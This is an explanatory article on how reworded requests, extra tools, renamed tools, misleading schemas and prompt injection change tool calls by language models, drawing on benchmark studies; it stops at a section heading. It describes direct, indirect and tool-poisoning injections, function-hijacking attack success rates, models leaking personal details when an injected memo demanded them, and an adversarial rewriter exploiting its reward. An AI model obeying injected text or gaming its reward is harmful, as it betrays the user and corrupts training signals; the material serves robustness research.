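# How small changes to a prompt disrupt function selection and argument filling in tool-calling language models

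## How a language model calls a function, and what text can disturb it

Tool calling, or function calling, is how a large language model gets other software to act. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a calendar or place an order for shares itself. It can write a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a function and gives values for its arguments. An ordinary program can then read the request, run the function and return the result. An AI agent is mostly a language model that repeats this process until it has finished a task.

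Everything the model uses to write the call is also text: the user's request, the list of available functions, and the results of earlier calls. Small changes to that text can change the call. Rewording a question may lead the model to choose a different function, and so may adding a new tool to the list. An attacker who can write even one line of the input may be able to choose which function the model calls. Researchers study this by making a controlled change to the input, called a perturbation, and checking whether the call changes.

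### From request to result

A hypothetical calendar assistant has three tools. `reschedule_event` moves an existing event, `create_event` adds a new one, and `propose_new_time` sends an event's organiser a request to change the time. The user types, "Move my budget review to Friday 12 June at 3 pm."

Along with the request, the application gives the model a description of each tool, the tool schema. For the first tool it might look like this:

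```json
{
  "name": "reschedule_event",
  "description": "Moves an existing event to a new date and time.",
  "parameters": {
    "event_title": {"type": "string", "description": "Event to move"},
    "new_date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
    "new_time": {"type": "string", "description": "24-hour HH:MM"}
  },
  "required": ["event_title", "new_date", "new_time"]
}
```

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) separates a tool's metadata (its name, parameters and description) from its implementation, the code that performs the action, such as moving an event. The model usually works from the metadata alone, and nothing guarantees that it matches the implementation.

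The model now has two jobs. Function selection means choosing one of the three tools, or none of them if none fits. Argument filling means giving the chosen function its argument names and values; Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, use the older term slot filling. The correct call is:

`reschedule_event(event_title="Budget review", new_date="2026-06-12", new_time="15:00")`

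The application parses this line and runs the function, and the calendar software returns a confirmation or an error message. The application adds this result to the model's input, and the model either answers the user or writes another call.

Even in this easy case, the model must convert "3 pm" to "15:00", and the application must supply today's date because the request doesn't give the year. Test designers sometimes overlook the missing date too. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) audited 506 conversational test items and added missing date information to 85 of them, because the reference answers contained a year that the conversation never mentioned.

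A call can go wrong in four basic ways.

| Error | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | `create_event(event_title="Budget review", date="2026-06-12", time="15:00")` | A second budget review appears and the old one stays |
| Invented argument name | `reschedule_event(event_title="Budget review", new_date="2026-06-12", start_time="15:00")` | The function has no `start_time`, so the call fails |
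| Missing argument | `reschedule_event(event_title="Budget review", new_date="2026-06-12")` | The call fails, or lenient software guesses a time |
| Wrong value | `reschedule_event(event_title="Budget review", new_date="2026-06-12", new_time="03:00")` | The meeting moves to 3 am |

Software that checks calls against the schema can catch an invented name or a missing required argument before anything runs, but it cannot catch `create_event` or `03:00`, because both belong to well-formed calls. Agarwal and colleagues describe a share-trading task where the user wants to buy 150 shares. Changing "Buy" to "Sell" reverses the trade, and one extra digit makes the order ten times too large.

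The order in which the model writes the call matters as well. Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, describe the usual format as a function name followed by the values of its arguments. A language model generates text from left to right, each piece conditional on everything before it, so the probability of a whole call given the input $x$ splits into a selection term and a series of filling terms:

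$$P(\text{call} \mid x) = P(\text{name} \mid x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid \text{name}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, x)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the arguments. A perturbation that changes the name therefore also changes what the model conditions on when it writes the arguments. After writing `create_event`, for example, the model is more likely to continue with `date` than with `new_date`. A perturbation can also leave the name alone and change a single argument, so it helps to know which part of a call went wrong as well as whether the call went wrong.

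### Who writes the text the model reads

The user writes the request. The application's developer writes the standing instructions, called the system prompt, and perhaps the schemas of some in-house tools. Outside publishers write the schemas of the tools they offer. Tool output can come from almost anyone. For example, if the assistant looks up the budget review, the returned notes field contains whatever the sender of the invitation typed there.

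Outside schemas often arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under the protocol's specification, the application sends a `tools/list` request to a publisher's server and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. Once the model has selected a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request and the server returns the result. The list may change, so the model may read descriptions that differ from those the developer reviewed. When the protocol's maintainers released the current version in July, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

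Text from all of these writers reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. Belkhiter and colleagues write the sequence as $x_{1:s}$, with the available functions first, followed by the user's query. The model computes the probability of each function given the whole sequence. It has no separate channels for instructions and data, so in principle any token, whoever wrote it, can raise or lower the probability of any function.

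Most model providers use special markers to show where a tool call begins, and applications commonly add headings such as "policy" or "retrieved document" to label parts of the input. These labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model follows them only as far as it was trained to. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this with five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models. They combined a task, a privacy policy, an invented user profile, an outside memo and a response format into one labelled string. The memo presented personal details such as age and income as mandatory. In 40 of the 90 sessions where the policy restricted those details, the models included them in the call anyway. Such a call can fit its schema and still send information the user never agreed to share, so Dong and colleagues separate syntactic validity (the call fits the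 interface) from semantic authorization (the operation and its contents are permitted for that purpose and destination).

### Noise, misleading schemas and injection

Some changes to the sequence are incidental noise, meaning that nobody intends them to alter the outcome and the correct call stays the same. For example, the user types "shift" instead of "move" or misspells "budget", or the developer installs a fourth calendar tool. Researchers imitate these changes with meaning-preserving perturbations, and a reliable model should write an equivalent call before and after. Adding similar tools makes selection harder without changing the right answer. `propose_new_time` is a distractor tool because it resembles the correct choice but is wrong for a user who only wants the event moved.

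A misleading schema is a different problem, because it describes a tool falsely or ambiguously. This can happen through carelessness. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a function named `parse_data`, which might parse JSON in one application and CSV files in another, and a parameter named `timeout`, which might expect a whole number of seconds or a string such as "10s". A model that has seen one usage in training may assume it where the other applies. A publisher can also mislead on purpose, by writing a description that oversells the tool. If `create_event` falsely claimed to "set the time of any event", a model that chose it because of that claim would have read the schema correctly.

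Prompt injection goes further because the attacker's text works as an instruction, steering the model away from what the user or developer asked for, perhaps towards deleting the event or sending the calendar to a stranger. It can overlap with a misleading schema, as when a tool's description both promotes the tool and instructs the model to prefer it in every case.

Dong and colleagues classify injections by how the adversarial instructions reach the model. In a direct injection, the instructions are in input that goes straight to the model, such as the user's message. In an indirect injection, they are in outside material that the application later adds to the context, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. For the calendar assistant, hostile text in the user's message is a direct injection, even if the user pasted it from elsewhere without reading it. An instruction in the notes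 of an invitation is an indirect injection, and the user may never see it. Song and colleagues also classify tool poisoning, in which the instruction is hidden in a tool's description, as indirect. The poisoned tool does not have to run for the attack to work, because its description is already in the context while the model chooses among the other tools.

### How researchers score a call

Many experiments on tool-call robustness take their tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. They built it from functions and prompts that experts curated and users contributed. The first version covered single-turn calls. Later versions added functions from companies and open-source contributors, then multi-turn conversations, then web search, memory and format sensitivity.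 Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* record lists 4,133 items.

A BFCL "simple" task offers one function and expects one call, so it mainly tests argument filling. A "multiple" task also expects one call but offers several functions, so it tests function selection. The "multiple" set in BFCL's third version has 200 tasks with two to four functions each. Robustness experiments repeatedly use this set because its tasks are fairly easy for current models and the right function is known.

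Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the benchmark to an open collection of model tests, shows a complete item. A user describes a die with a 60% chance of rolling a six and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only function is `calc_binomial_probability`, with parameters `n`, `k` and `p`. The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, although the user never mentions trials, successes or the number 0.6.

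BFCL usually grades a single-turn call by its structure. A parser turns the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which separates the function name from the argument names and their values. The checker then compares the function name and the argument names, types and values with a reference. Because a value can often be written correctly in several ways, the reference holds a list of acceptable answers. For the calendar task, `event_title` might accept both "Budget review" and "Budget review meeting". The checker marks a correct answer as an error if it is missing from the list, which matters a great deal when researchers reword requests.

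Plain accuracy marks the whole call as right or wrong. The wrong function, `create_event`, and the wrong time, `03:00`, both score zero, so accuracy cannot show which part of the call a perturbation broke. *RGFC* (2026) proposes separate scores for the function name, the required parameters and the argument values. However, its name score checks only that the name is on the list of registered functions, so `create_event` would pass.

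Execution-based scoring runs the calls and checks the result. For multi-turn tasks, BFCL simulates environments such as a file system or a trading account and compares the resulting state with the expected one. A model can therefore pass even if it creates a duplicate budget review, notices the mistake, deletes the duplicate and moves the original. Such recoveries are common. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the end state of each turn, they found that between 12% and 45% of a model's correct turns included at least one failed call. They could not score their other test sets this way because those involved thousands of functions, many of them private, that they had no means to run.

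Some tasks have no suitable function, and the right response is to call nothing. These tasks are scored only on whether a call appears, so a model that fails to respond can do well by accident, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes.

Attack experiments also report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on how success is defined, and Belkhiter and colleagues use two definitions. Their function-name rate counts every call to the attacker's function, while their slot-filling rate counts only calls that also have the number and types of arguments the function requires. In one baseline attack, a larger model wrote a tempting extra function for each request. This attack scored 0.80 on the function-name rate but only 0.59 on the slot-filling rate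 against the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Their own optimised attack scored 0.97 and 0.88 on the same model. Neither rate measures whether the argument values would be useful to the attacker.

An attack can make a model fail a task without making it do what the attacker intended. In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) tried to make models call a planted function on 172 BFCL tasks. Llama-3.2-3B got 66% of the tasks right with no attack. Under direct injection, it got 20% right and called the planted function in 58% of cases. In the remaining 22%, it neither got the task right nor called the planted function.

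Papers also differ in how they report a loss of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of correct calls on unperturbed inputs. Subtracting the perturbed accuracy gives the drop in percentage points, and dividing that drop by the clean accuracy gives the relative drop. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded the requests, Llama3.1-70B fell from 0.965 to 0.825, a drop of 14 points, or 14.5% in relative terms, which they round to 15%. The two figures are close because the clean accuracy was near 1. They differ more for weaker models. In one of Dolcetti and colleagues' tool-poisoning tests, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.66 to 0.50, which is 16 points but a relative drop of 24%. A loss can also be expressed as a rise in the error rate. Llama3.1-70B's error rate rose fivefold, from 3.5% to 17.5%, which is 28 more failed tasks out of 200.

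Small drops in score should be interpreted cautiously because models do not always write the same call for the same prompt. Agarwal and colleagues ran their tests 20 times on unchanged prompts and found that 10–22% of each model's outcomes flipped at least once. Similarly, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that adding distractor tools occasionally corrected a call that the model had got wrong with the original list. On a 200-task set, each task is worth half a percentage point, so a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence that the perturbation had any effect.

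## Reworded requests and longer tool lists

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor at IBM tested nine models with reworded requests and with longer tool lists, and presented the results at a workshop in May 2025. Rewording lowered accuracy far more than the extra tools did, but most of that drop probably comes from how BFCL scores answers.

### How the IBM test works

The test starts with 200 single-turn BFCL tasks, which have an average of 2.7 tools each. Llama3.1-70B reworded every request under instructions to keep the meaning identical and preserve numbers and names. For example, a request for the depreciated value of a 200,000-dollar property after five years at 3% a year became a question about what a 200,000-dollar asset is worth after five years if it loses 3 percent of its worth each year. Both versions need the same function and the same three numbers. One author read 50 of the rewrites and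 found no change in meaning or in parameter values.

To create the extra tools, Llama3.1-70B first wrote related requests that the original function could not answer. For a request about the most points a player has scored in an NBA game, for example, it wrote one about the longest winning streak in NBA history. CodeLlama-13B then wrote functions to answer the new requests, such as `basketball.records_history`, in the style of the existing functions.

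Sometimes a new function did the same job as the original under another name, as `translate_sent` does for `sentence.translate`. BFCL accepts only the original, so a model that chose the new one would lose the point unfairly. To prevent this, the authors turned each function's name, description and parameters into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They dropped any new function whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original's. Each request gained about three distractor tools on average, which brought the average list to 5.6 tools.

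Every model answered the 200 tasks in their original form, then with reworded requests, then with the original requests and longer tool lists. No test combined the two changes. The relative drops in this table are calculated from the raw scores.

| Model | Original | Reworded request | Relative drop | Longer tool list | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.965 | 0.825 | 14.5% | 0.925 | 4.1% |
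| Llama3.3-70B | 0.945 | 0.785 | 16.9% | 0.905 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.965 | 0.835 | 13.5% | 0.950 | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.975 | 0.850 | 12.8% | 0.965 | 1.0% |
| Granite3.1-8B | 0.945 | 0.770 | 18.5% | 0.870 | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17.3% | 0.870 | 5.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.845 | 7.7% | 0.890 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17.3% | 0.870 | 5.9% |
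| o1-mini | 0.905 | 0.770 | 14.9% | 0.885 | 2.2% |

Eight of the nine rows agree with the percentages that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor print beside their scores. The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they print drops of 11% and 2%. Its three raw scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's, but its breakdown of error types is different, so the scores were probably copied by mistake. If the printed percentages and the original score of 0.925 are right, Haiku scored about 0.82 on reworded requests and 0.91 with longer lists. With or without Haiku, scores drop by roughly 8–19% for rewording and 1–8% for longer lists.

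Each model got 14 to 35 fewer of the 200 tasks right when requests were reworded, and 2 to 15 fewer when tool lists were longer. The smallest of these drops could easily be run-to-run variation. The largest drop in both tests was for Granite3.1-8B, the only model in the group with a stated size as small as 8 billion parameters.

### The "Miami, FL" problem

One BFCL request reads, "What is the humidity level in Miami,Florida in the upcoming 7 days?" The right function is `weather.humidity_forecast`, and the answer list accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" for its `location` argument. Llama3.1-70B reworded the request and shortened the place to "Miami,FL". The tested models then wrote "Miami, FL" as the location, and the checker marked their calls wrong.

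The checker rejected "Miami, FL", though any weather service that understands "Miami, Florida" should understand it. The answer list also accepts "FL" alone, which is a worse answer because it names a state instead of a city. Whoever wrote the list was thinking of the original request, which doesn't contain "Miami, FL". The paraphrasing model was told to preserve names, and in a sense it did, but it changed how the name was written.

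Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that many of the reworded requests altered named entities, such as places, and that mismatched parameter values made up 70–90% of the errors on these requests. They attributed most of the failures to the scoring method.

The raw scores support them, at least for function selection. Llama3.1-70B got 7 of the original tasks wrong and 35 of the reworded ones. If 70–90% of those 35 errors are value mismatches, about 4 to 10 are errors of other kinds, compared with 7 errors of all kinds before rewording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have 3 to 9 other errors after rewording, compared with 17 of all kinds before. Rewording is therefore unlikely to have often led the models to choose the wrong function.

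It is harder to say how many of the value mismatches were acceptable answers, because a mismatch can also be a real mistake. For example, a model that wrote 3 for the depreciation rate where the function expects 0.03 would fall into the same category as one that wrote "Miami, FL". The authors suggest comparing values by meaning instead of by exact match, but they left that to future work. The true effect of rewording is therefore probably well below 8–19%, but their data are not enough to estimate it.

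### Better ways to mark a call

Patil and colleagues chose to compare syntax trees because the method scales easily to thousands of functions, but it depends on complete answer lists.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often calls are marked wrongly on ordinary requests that have not been reworded. They marked 2,351 single-turn BFCL calls by GPT-5.3-chat twice, once with BFCL's checker and once with their own more tolerant one. The score was 84.13% with BFCL's checker and 86.73% with theirs. Their checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's had rejected, nearly a fifth of all BFCL's rejections, and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted.

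Some of the reported faults concern how a value is written. BFCL's checker treats "15 June" and "15th June" as different dates. It rejects a list of search keywords in the wrong order, even where order makes no difference. It also rejects a call that omits `page=0`, although the tool's description gives 0 as the default. On four other datasets, BFCL's checker and the new one gave very different scores. On one of them, Glaive, the same model's outputs scored 43.99% with BFCL's checker and 88.46% with the new one. Part of that gap arises because BFCL's checker crashes on parameters that contain nested objects, which is unrelated to wording. Still, a checker that works fairly well on the requests it was written for can fail badly on others, and paraphrasing a BFCL task makes it somewhat less like those original requests.

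The tolerant checker first standardises capital letters, spaces, punctuation and timestamps. If a multi-word value still doesn't match, it compares embeddings and accepts a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more. Embeddings can place two different values close together, so the checker may accept some wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this with unit tests and by reading random entries.

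Another option, which Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also mention, is to have a language model judge each call. Agarwal and colleagues tried this but abandoned it because the judge often passed calls with subtly wrong parameter values, a serious weakness when testing argument filling.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared several automatic scorers with human experts, who read the full record of each attempt. The experts disagreed with BFCL's verdict on 40 of 200 tasks. This figure does not carry over to the IBM test, because the failures that the authors examined closely came from multi-turn tasks, which BFCL scores by their end state. End-state scoring also relies on exact matches, so a stray punctuation mark can fail a task that the model completed. Using a language model as the judge doesn't reliably fix this. The experts disagreed with 12 of 89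 such verdicts on the MCP-Atlas benchmark and 29 of 95 on LiveMCPBench. On LiveMCPBench, 23 complete reruns of one setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the tested model didn't act identically each time.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose checking only the facts that matter to the user, such as whether the calendar now contains the event, and using a model judge only for qualities like the tone of a reply. Their benchmark does this, and its verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 attempts. It was too strict on the other 19. The tasks were different from BFCL's, so the two agreement rates aren't directly comparable.

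Paraphrase tests are easier to fix, because researchers can add each new spelling to the answer list when they generate the rewrite, or discard rewrites that alter a name or number. The performance loss can be small in other test conditions. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of less than 5% from typos and paraphrases.

### What goes wrong with a longer list

The "Miami, FL" problem hardly affects the tests with longer tool lists, because the request keeps its original wording and a value copied from it should still match the answer list. The losses in these tests are smaller, but a larger share of them come from actual model errors.

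In an example from Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, the user asks, "What is the ranking of Manchester United in Premier League?" With the longer tool list, a model wrote `football_league.ranking("premier league")`, which returns the whole league table. The better call was `sports_ranking("Manchester United", "premier league")`. The model's call had the right sport and league but left out the team. This mistake might do little harm, since an agent could then read Manchester United's position from the table. A similar mistake with a tool that cancels bookings would be much more serious.

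With longer tool lists, calls to the wrong function made up 23% (Llama3.3-70B) to 56% (DeepSeek-V2.5) of failures. Llama3.3-70B's most common failure, at 46%, was calling the wrong number of functions, usually two instead of one. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini sometimes wrote calls with broken syntax, as did only one of the other seven models. Wrong parameter values accounted for 23% to 71% of failures, so errors in argument filling can accompany extra tools even when the model selects the right function.

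These shares come from very few cases. Qwen2.5-72B got seven tasks wrong with the longer lists, so its 71% for wrong parameter values is about five tasks. It also got five tasks wrong with the original lists, and some of those may be among the seven.

The similarity filter could bias the result in either direction. A new function that does the same job but is described in very different words might score below 0.8 and stay in the list, and a model that chose it would lose the point unfairly. But the filter also removes the functions most similar to the right one, including wrong ones that would have been the hardest to reject. The test also adds only about three tools. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor mention a software agent with about 1,200. A search step normally shortens such a list before the model reads it, but the shortened list could easily hold more than six. Also, nobody wrote these distractors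 to make the model choose them, as an adversary would.

### Training a model to find hard requests

In *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Bo and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and Tongji University deliberately searched for rewordings that cause errors, whereas Llama3.1-70B generated its paraphrases without information about which ones would do so. The researchers trained one language model, the query model, to reword requests so that a second one, the function-calling model, writes the wrong call. They then trained the function-calling model on those requests.

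The query model starts from an existing request with a known correct call, $\hat{y}$, and writes a new version. The function-calling model answers the new version with a call $y$. A third, larger model acts as judge and decides whether the rewrite is fair. The query model's reward is

$$R_Q = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the rewrite is valid and } y \neq \hat{y} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

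and the function-calling model's reward is

$$R_F = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y = \hat{y} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Guo and colleagues call this a zero-sum game because the two rewards always add up to zero when a rewrite is valid. Invalid rewrites are an exception, since the query model then gets −1 whatever the other model does. Without that penalty, the query model could win by writing nonsense.

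The judge tests validity in two stages. It first answers the rewritten request without step-by-step reasoning, and the rewrite passes if the judge picks the same tool as the original correct call, regardless of the arguments. The judge then reasons about the rewrites that passed to find problems such as missing key fields or a request written from the assistant's point of view instead of the user's. Both stages are used because reasoning about every rewrite would be slow, and the quick check alone made too many mistakes.

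Reinforcement learning has a habit of settling on one trick that works and repeating it, which would make poor training data. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues add a diversity term to the query model's objective:

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{2}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\right)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings of two rewrites from the same batch of $B$. The fraction times the sum is the average distance between rewrites, so the term grows as they become less alike. In a large batch the average distance cannot go much above 1. Since the weight $\alpha$ is 0.05, the term adds at most about 0.05 to the reward, a weak incentive compared with the 2 gained by turning a failed rewrite into a successful one. The authors also keep failures from the entire training run instead of only the end, and they stop training once the average reward levels off. These two choices probably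 help at least as much as the term does.

Training alternates between the two models. The query model trains against a fixed function-calling model and collects rewrites that cause failures. The function-calling model then trains on those rewrites, each paired with the correct call for the original request, and the updated model becomes the next target. Guo and colleagues ran two rounds. The first used about 1,700 requests that people at the company had annotated for real tools, and the second added 300 from a public dataset in which one request needs several calls. The query model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the judge was Qwen3-32B.

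Their pseudocode seems to contain a slip. It collects rewrites with negative rewards just after computing the query model's reward, but a negative query-model reward means the rewrite was invalid or too easy. The main text describes collecting the function-calling model's failures instead, which makes more sense.

### Can a rewrite change the right answer?

The filter checks the tool name by a fixed rule but relies on the judge to assess the arguments. Guo and colleagues chose this because arguments can have several correct values, as in the "Miami, FL" example, so an exact comparison would discard many good rewrites. But each rewrite keeps the original call, including its arguments, as its label, even though a rewrite can change the correct arguments without changing the correct tool.

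Suppose the original request is "Move my budget review to Friday 12 June at 3 pm", and the query model rewrites it as "Move my budget review to Friday 12 June, after lunch." The judge picks `reschedule_event`, so the rewrite passes the first stage. In the second stage, the judge has to detect that the request no longer specifies 3 pm, but it might miss this because "after lunch" gives a rough time and no field is obviously missing. The function-calling model then reasonably writes `new_time="13:00"`, which doesn't match the stored "15:00". The query model gets +1 for this, and the pair goes into the training data, where it teaches the function-calling model that "after lunch" means 15:00.

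*ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test set for tool-calling agents, puts paraphrases in one category and requests with vague or missing details in another. Every item in the second category still has a planned way to recover those details. The ByteDance filter relies on a language model to make the same distinction.

Even a small leak would matter, because a rewrite with a wrong label nearly always looks like a success. Let $b$ be the share of accepted rewrites whose correct arguments have changed, and $q$ the rate at which the function-calling model truly fails on the rest. If the model always answers the changed requests correctly, and so never matches the old label, the share of bad labels among the collected failures is

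$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)\,q}$$

If a hypothetical 2% of the rewrites that pass the filter are bad, and the model fails on 20% of the fair ones, about 9% of the collected failures have bad labels. If the model fails on only 5% of the fair ones, 29% do. Better models would therefore get worse training data from the same filter. Training would probably also increase the share of bad rewrites, since the query model is rewarded for each one that gets through.

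Harmless changes of spelling can cause the same problem. The reward formula compares the whole call with the stored one. If it requires an exact match, changing "Florida" to "FL" in the request is an easy way to get the function-calling model's call marked wrong, and the model then learns to write "Florida" when the user writes "FL". That might raise its BFCL score without making it more useful.

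The filter's first stage also discards fair rewrites that are so hard that the judge, Qwen3-32B, picks the wrong tool. The query model can therefore only find function-selection mistakes that the judge doesn't make. As the function-calling model approaches the judge's ability, there should be fewer such mistakes to find, and a growing share of the apparent failures will involve arguments, where the filter is weakest.

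Guo and colleagues don't report how many accepted rewrites had changed arguments, but they blame these rewrites for part of their weakest result, which came from Qwen3-8B, the largest model they trained. They say that more of the rewrites for this model were low-quality ones that exploited the reward, and that using a judge the size of Qwen3-32B makes this more likely for large models. Having people compare every argument in a few hundred accepted rewrites with the stored call would take little work and would show how common the changes are.

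### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues tested the trained models on BFCL. Its "non-live" tasks come from experts and its "live" tasks from users. Relevance detection tests whether a model makes a call when a suitable function exists, and irrelevance detection tests whether it makes no call when none does. The overall score also includes harder parts of the benchmark, so it can be lower than the scores for all four of these categories. To see whether the adversarial search helped, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on about the same number of rewrites from an ordinary language model. The table gives percentages before training and after two rounds of reinforcement learning.

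| Model | Overall | Overall, ordinary rewrites | Non-live | Live | Relevance | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.3 → 44.2 | 42.6 | 56.7 → 69.1 | 53.9 → 61.8 | 66.7 → 77.8 | 90.4 → 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8 → 49.9 | 47.3 | 78.0 → 80.4 | 55.9 → 69.2 | 94.4 → 94.4 | 55.6 → 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2 → 52.9 | 51.0 | 87.3 → 86.2 | 68.4 → 72.9 | 100 → 88.9 | 62.2 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 → 52.9 | 53.0 | 88.9 → 87.5 | 73.9 → 73.0 | 94.4 → 88.9 | 71.4 → 69.8 |

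The two smallest models gained five or six points overall. The paper's text calls the second of these Qwen2.5-7B, but its table of results lists Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen3-4B gained less than one point, and Qwen3-8B lost nearly three, with a lower score on every test set. The relevance scores come from only 18 tasks, so Qwen3-4B's fall from 100% to 88.9% is a difference of two tasks. Qwen3-0.6B's drop in irrelevance detection is more worrying, because the trained model much more often calls a function when it should call none. According to the paper, the untrained model tends to refuse a wide range of requests, which earns high marks on this test.

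Much of the improvement came from training on rewrites of any kind. For Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary rewrites added 3.3 points, and adversarial ones added another 1.6. The advantage of adversarial rewrites was similar when the authors fine-tuned the same model directly on the correct calls, at 1.4 points with full fine-tuning and 1.6 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. But full fine-tuning left the model worse than before with either kind of rewrite. The advantage was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.9 for Qwen3-4B, but there was none for Qwen3-8B. The advantage is small, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance, but finding it in all three smaller models is some evidence that it is real.

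Scores also swung widely between rounds. Qwen2.5-3B's non-live accuracy fell from 78.0% to 41.5% after the first round of adversarial training, then rose to 80.4% after the second. Guo and colleagues say the model had not yet fitted the data after one round. Another explanation is that the first round concentrated on requests with a single call, which may have made the model less likely to write several calls, and the 300 requests added in the second round reversed this. Ordinary rewrites produced a similar fall and partial recovery in the same model, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, some of the gain between rounds comes from the new requests rather than from adversarial rewriting.

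Guo and colleagues also did not test robustness directly. They measured the trained models' accuracy on BFCL's standard requests, not on new adversarial rewrites or paraphrases like IBM's. The results show that the training data helps small models on the benchmark, but not whether it makes them less sensitive to wording.

### Newer models

All nine models in the IBM test date from 2024 and were at the top of the BFCL leaderboard in January 2025. The ByteDance study appeared in 2026, but its newest function-calling models are from the Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment on 2026 models, although the IBM test data is public. Newer models have been tested on BFCL itself. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scores 84.5% with ordinary tool calls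 on 309 tasks from the benchmark's fourth version, but those requests have their original wording.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton came closest to repeating the IBM test in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task in two agent benchmarks: τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service requests such as refunds and changed bookings, and GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files. They divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. By the same measure, the models in the IBM test would score between 0.81 and 0.92.

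Models still differed substantially in how sensitive they were to paraphrase, and the latest ones had generally improved only modestly. The same models mostly coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail or changed the format of their data. The researchers call this counterintuitive because a reworded instruction should be easier to handle than a broken tool.

These results make it unlikely that BFCL's answer lists explain the whole effect of rewording, because the two benchmarks check whether the agent completed the task instead of comparing each argument with a list. But the results don't show which part of a tool call suffers. An agent may fail a reworded τ-bench task because it chose the wrong function, filled in the wrong booking number or misunderstood the airline's policy. The scores are also noisy. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because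 other researchers had found errors in the rest, and agents often failed to repeat their own successes on identical prompts. The cap also biases scores slightly downward, since a model that rewording doesn't affect will sometimes score below 1 by chance but can never score above it.

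## Renamed tools and parameters

If a developer renamed `reschedule_event` to `ABC` but left the description alone, the tool would still move events, and a model could still use it by relying on the description. Renaming therefore shows how much a model relies on names instead of the rest of the schema. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test of this. Most of the models tested lost accuracy when names changed, while people given the same documentation lost almost none.

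### The five environments

The benchmark has 568 tools and 105 user requests, 15 from each of seven areas such as personal life and financial transactions. Each request appears in five environments with different amounts of noise in the names. The table applies the rules to the calendar assistant.

| Environment | Change | What `reschedule_event` might become | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | `reschedule_event` | 105 |
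| Slight | Extra, missing or wrong characters, up to a third of the name | `reschdule_evXent` | 210 |
| Medium | Reversed name or random string | `tneve_eludehcser` or `kQ3v` | 210 |
| Heavy | Tools trade names | `create_event` | 210 |
| Union | One tool-name change plus one parameter change | `kQ3v`, with `new_date` also reversed | 105 |

In Slight, Medium and Heavy, half the cases change tool names and the other half change parameters. At the Medium level, for example, `new_date` could become `etad_wen`. Heavy's parameter cases may swap parameter names or add a required parameter with a random name to a tool. The new parameter's description specifies the short string the model should enter.

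The environments differ in both how many names change and how severely. Slight and Medium rename a random half of the tools in a list, so the right tool often keeps its name. Heavy's tool cases shuffle every name. A lower score in Heavy than in Medium is therefore weak evidence that swapped names are harder for models to handle than meaningless ones.

### Scores at each stage

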